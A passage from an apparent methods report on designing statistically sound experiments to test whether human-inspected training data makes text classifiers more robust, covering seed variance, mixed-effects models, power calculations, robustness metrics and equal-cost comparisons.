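| McCoy and colleagues | HANS, misleading word overlap | 100 | 12 |
| *Persuasion Index* | Three datasets | 10 each | 2 to 14 |
| *ParetoRSI-Gym* | Five subjects | 3 each | 1 to 7 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Greek reasoning | 3 | 4.4 |

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The Greek model scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of 2.3 to 27.7 points. The scores look more like the result of an occasional bad run than like even scatter. Experimenters should therefore publish every score as well as the average.

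Giving every arm the same seed does not control for the effect of the seed. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) points out that one seed can have very different effects on different models. The shared seed may therefore favor the model trained on the inspected set over the one trained on the random sample.

### An analysis that counts people and draws

Counting INSPECTOR's 700 hate-speech attacks as independent evidence would ignore the fact that only seven people chose the training sets. A mixed-effects model avoids this by estimating each source of variation separately. For a single attack, it could take the form

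log-odds of success = b₀ + b₁ × inspected + set + run + text.

Here "inspected" is 1 for a model trained on an inspected set and 0 for one trained on a random draw, so b₁ measures the effect of inspection. The last three terms are random effects, which allow for an inspector's set or a random draw being unusually good, a training run being lucky, and a test text being easy to attack. Treating inspectors and draws as random effects means regarding them as samples from all the people who might have inspected the pool and all possible random draws, so the conclusion applies to inspection in general and not only to these seven people.

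*Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023) compares language systems by fitting a statistical model to their scores twice, once with a term for the difference between systems and once without it. It then tests whether including the term makes the observed scores significantly more likely. The method can also show whether the difference depends on a property of the test texts. Here, that would show whether inspection helps only with misspelt texts.

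The estimated sizes of the random effects also show whether adding inspectors or adding training runs would make the comparison more precise. Suppose that robustness scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.05 between inspectors and 0.06 between training runs. Averaging over 20 inspectors with one run each gives a standard error of 0.017. One inspector with 20 runs takes the same amount of computing but gives a standard error of 0.052, about three times as large. With only one inspector, extra runs cannot reduce the standard error below 0.05.

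With only a few inspectors, the mixed-effects model can't estimate the variation between them well. A simpler check is to average the runs for each inspector and for each random draw, then compare the two sets of averages. Random draws need no labour, so the experimenter could make 100 of them and count how many match the typical inspector's average.

### How many attacks, runs and inspectors?

The number of attacks needed per arm to tell two success rates p₁ and p₂ apart is roughly

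n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for significance. The 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. For INSPECTOR's film-review rates of 0.61 and 0.59, n is about 9,400, and for the hate-speech rates of 0.50 and 0.34, it is about 145. With 100 attacks per model, the film-review test had almost no chance of detecting a difference as small as the observed 0.02.

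Those figures assume that every attack is independent and that training runs do not vary. If robustness varies between runs with standard deviation s, and each model faces m attacks, the number of runs needed per arm is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s² + p(1 − p)/m] / d²,

where d is the difference to detect and p is the typical success rate. The next table uses 1,000 attacks per model and a success rate of 0.4. It shows results for a standard deviation of 0.06, which the earlier discussion of INSPECTOR treated as plausible, and for 0.12, the figure from HANS.

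| Difference in success rate | Runs per arm, s = 0.06 | Runs per arm, s = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 151 | 575 |
| 0.05 | 25 | 92 |
| 0.10 | 7 | 23 |
| 0.16 | 3 | 9 |

The smallest numbers are too low, because the formula treats the spread as known. Running more than 1,000 attacks per model would hardly help, because by then nearly all the remaining variation comes from training. Testing every model on the same texts helps somewhat, because the analysis can then account for some texts being easier to attack.

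A fair comparison also needs enough inspectors to account for the variation between them. If the standard deviation is 0.05 between inspectors, 0.05 between random draws and 0.06 between training runs, and each set gets five runs, detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 21 inspectors and 21 draws, or 210 runs in total. That is easy with a model the size of BERT but expensive with a large one. The inspection would take little labour, at 20 minutes per person. An experimenter who can use only a few inspectors should plan to detect large effects and avoid interpreting small ones.

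### Accuracy that carries over, and robustness beyond it

Even with enough runs, the experimenter has to separate robustness from general accuracy. Effective robustness, defined earlier, does this by comparing a model's accuracy on shifted data with the accuracy predicted from its score on ordinary test data. Taori and colleagues made that prediction by fitting a line to the scores of models trained without special measures to improve robustness. In an inspection experiment, the experimenter could fit the line to the scores of models trained on random subsets of different sizes.

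Suppose those models average 60% accuracy on reviews from another website when they score 80% on ordinary reviews, and 1.5 points more for each additional point on ordinary reviews. The table shows a typical random-subset model and three possible results for inspection. Relative robustness, also from Taori and colleagues, is the raw change in shifted accuracy, measured here from the random-subset model.

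| Training set | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 82 | 63 | 63 | 0 | – |
| Inspected, result A | 86 | 69 | 69 | 0 | +6 |
| Inspected, result B | 84 | 70 | 66 | +4 | +7 |
| Inspected, result C | 76 | 58 | 54 | +4 | −5 |

In result A, inspection makes the model more accurate on both tests, and its shifted accuracy rises as expected. Result B is a gain in robustness in the stricter sense. In result C, the model loses less accuracy under the shift than expected but is worse on both tests, so the result is undesirable. Adversarially trained image models can show the same pattern as result C. On a test of nearly identical video frames, Taori and colleagues found that such models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but those with one common design had an average relative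 robustness of −8.5 points. They recommend requiring both measures to be positive.

Measuring effective robustness depends on ordinary accuracy predicting shifted accuracy reasonably well. It did for most of the natural shifts that Taori and colleagues studied, but not for McCoy and colleagues' 100 models, which had almost the same ordinary scores but very different HANS scores. In that case, a single model's effective robustness mostly reflects its random seed, and only averages over many runs are informative. The method also works poorly on tests built from one model's mistakes. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 network had misclassified, weaker models scored near chance while stronger ones improved steeply, so a single line did not fit the results.

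### Several shifts as well as attacks

A fair comparison needs more than one shifted test, because the same training data can raise accuracy on one and lower it on another. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test data. A standard set of image alterations raised average accuracy from 62.4% to 69.3% on datasets where the researchers had created the shift, but lowered it from 53.9% to 48.8% on three datasets with naturally occurring shifts. With models already trained on ImageNet, the alterations instead lowered accuracy slightly on the created shifts, from 81.5% to 80.6%, and raised it on the natural ones, from 61.6% to 66.5%.

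Across all their experiments, Jeon and colleagues found that methods which helped with one shift tended to help with others, but an experimenter can't know in advance whether results on different shifts will conflict. For a hate-speech filter, suitable tests would include posts from another platform, posts from a later year and posts about groups that the training data rarely mention. Annotators should apply the same definition of hate speech to all of them, or a change of definition will look like a loss of robustness. The experimenter should choose training settings on ordinary validation data and keep the shifted tests for the final comparison.

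The attacks should include at least one that resembles alterations in the pool, such as misspelling, and one that does not, such as replacing words with synonyms. The usual attack success rate leaves out texts that a model misclassified before the attack, so it may score different models on different texts. Measuring accuracy under attack over all the test texts avoids this problem. Reporting that accuracy separately for each class also reveals whether a model resists attacks by always giving the same answer.

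### A second comparison at equal cost

Comparing inspected and randomly sampled sets of equal size measures the value of an inspector's judgment. A developer deciding whether to pay for inspection also needs to know what else the money could buy.

At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, a 20-minute session with INSPECTOR costs $5 and yields about 277 film-review texts. WANLI's examples cost about 0.18 cents each to generate, so $5 would buy about 2,750 additional unchecked texts. An equal-cost comparison therefore sets 277 inspected texts against roughly 3,000 randomly sampled ones.

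Whether inspection or extra unchecked texts should help more depends on whether the errors in the pool are random or follow a pattern. Suppose that 30% of the pool's labels are wrong and that inspection reduces this to 12.5%, as in the earlier example. If the errors are random, the rough formula for label noise implies that the inspected texts are worth 156 clean ones and the 3,000 unchecked texts about 480. Inspection would then be the better purchase only if generating a text cost more than about 0.7 cents. If the errors follow a pattern, the extra texts repeat the same mistakes, and inspection could be the better purchase however little a text costs to generate. Extra texts are also worth less when they are further alterations of the same few originals.

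The same $5 could pay someone to label real examples. Participants using INSPECTOR's plain version identified 82 correctly labelled film-review texts in 20 minutes, so a person could probably label at least that many real reviews in that time. Real reviews from the setting where the model will be used may improve robustness more than any selection from a synthetic pool, because they can include kinds of text the generator never produces.

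The experiment should repeat this comparison at several budgets, since the best way to spend the money may change as the training set grows. The costs should include setting up the inspection tool, the examples that inspectors read and reject, and the extra computing needed to train on a larger set. A developer who will train many models on the same data pays for inspection once but pays for the extra computing with every model.
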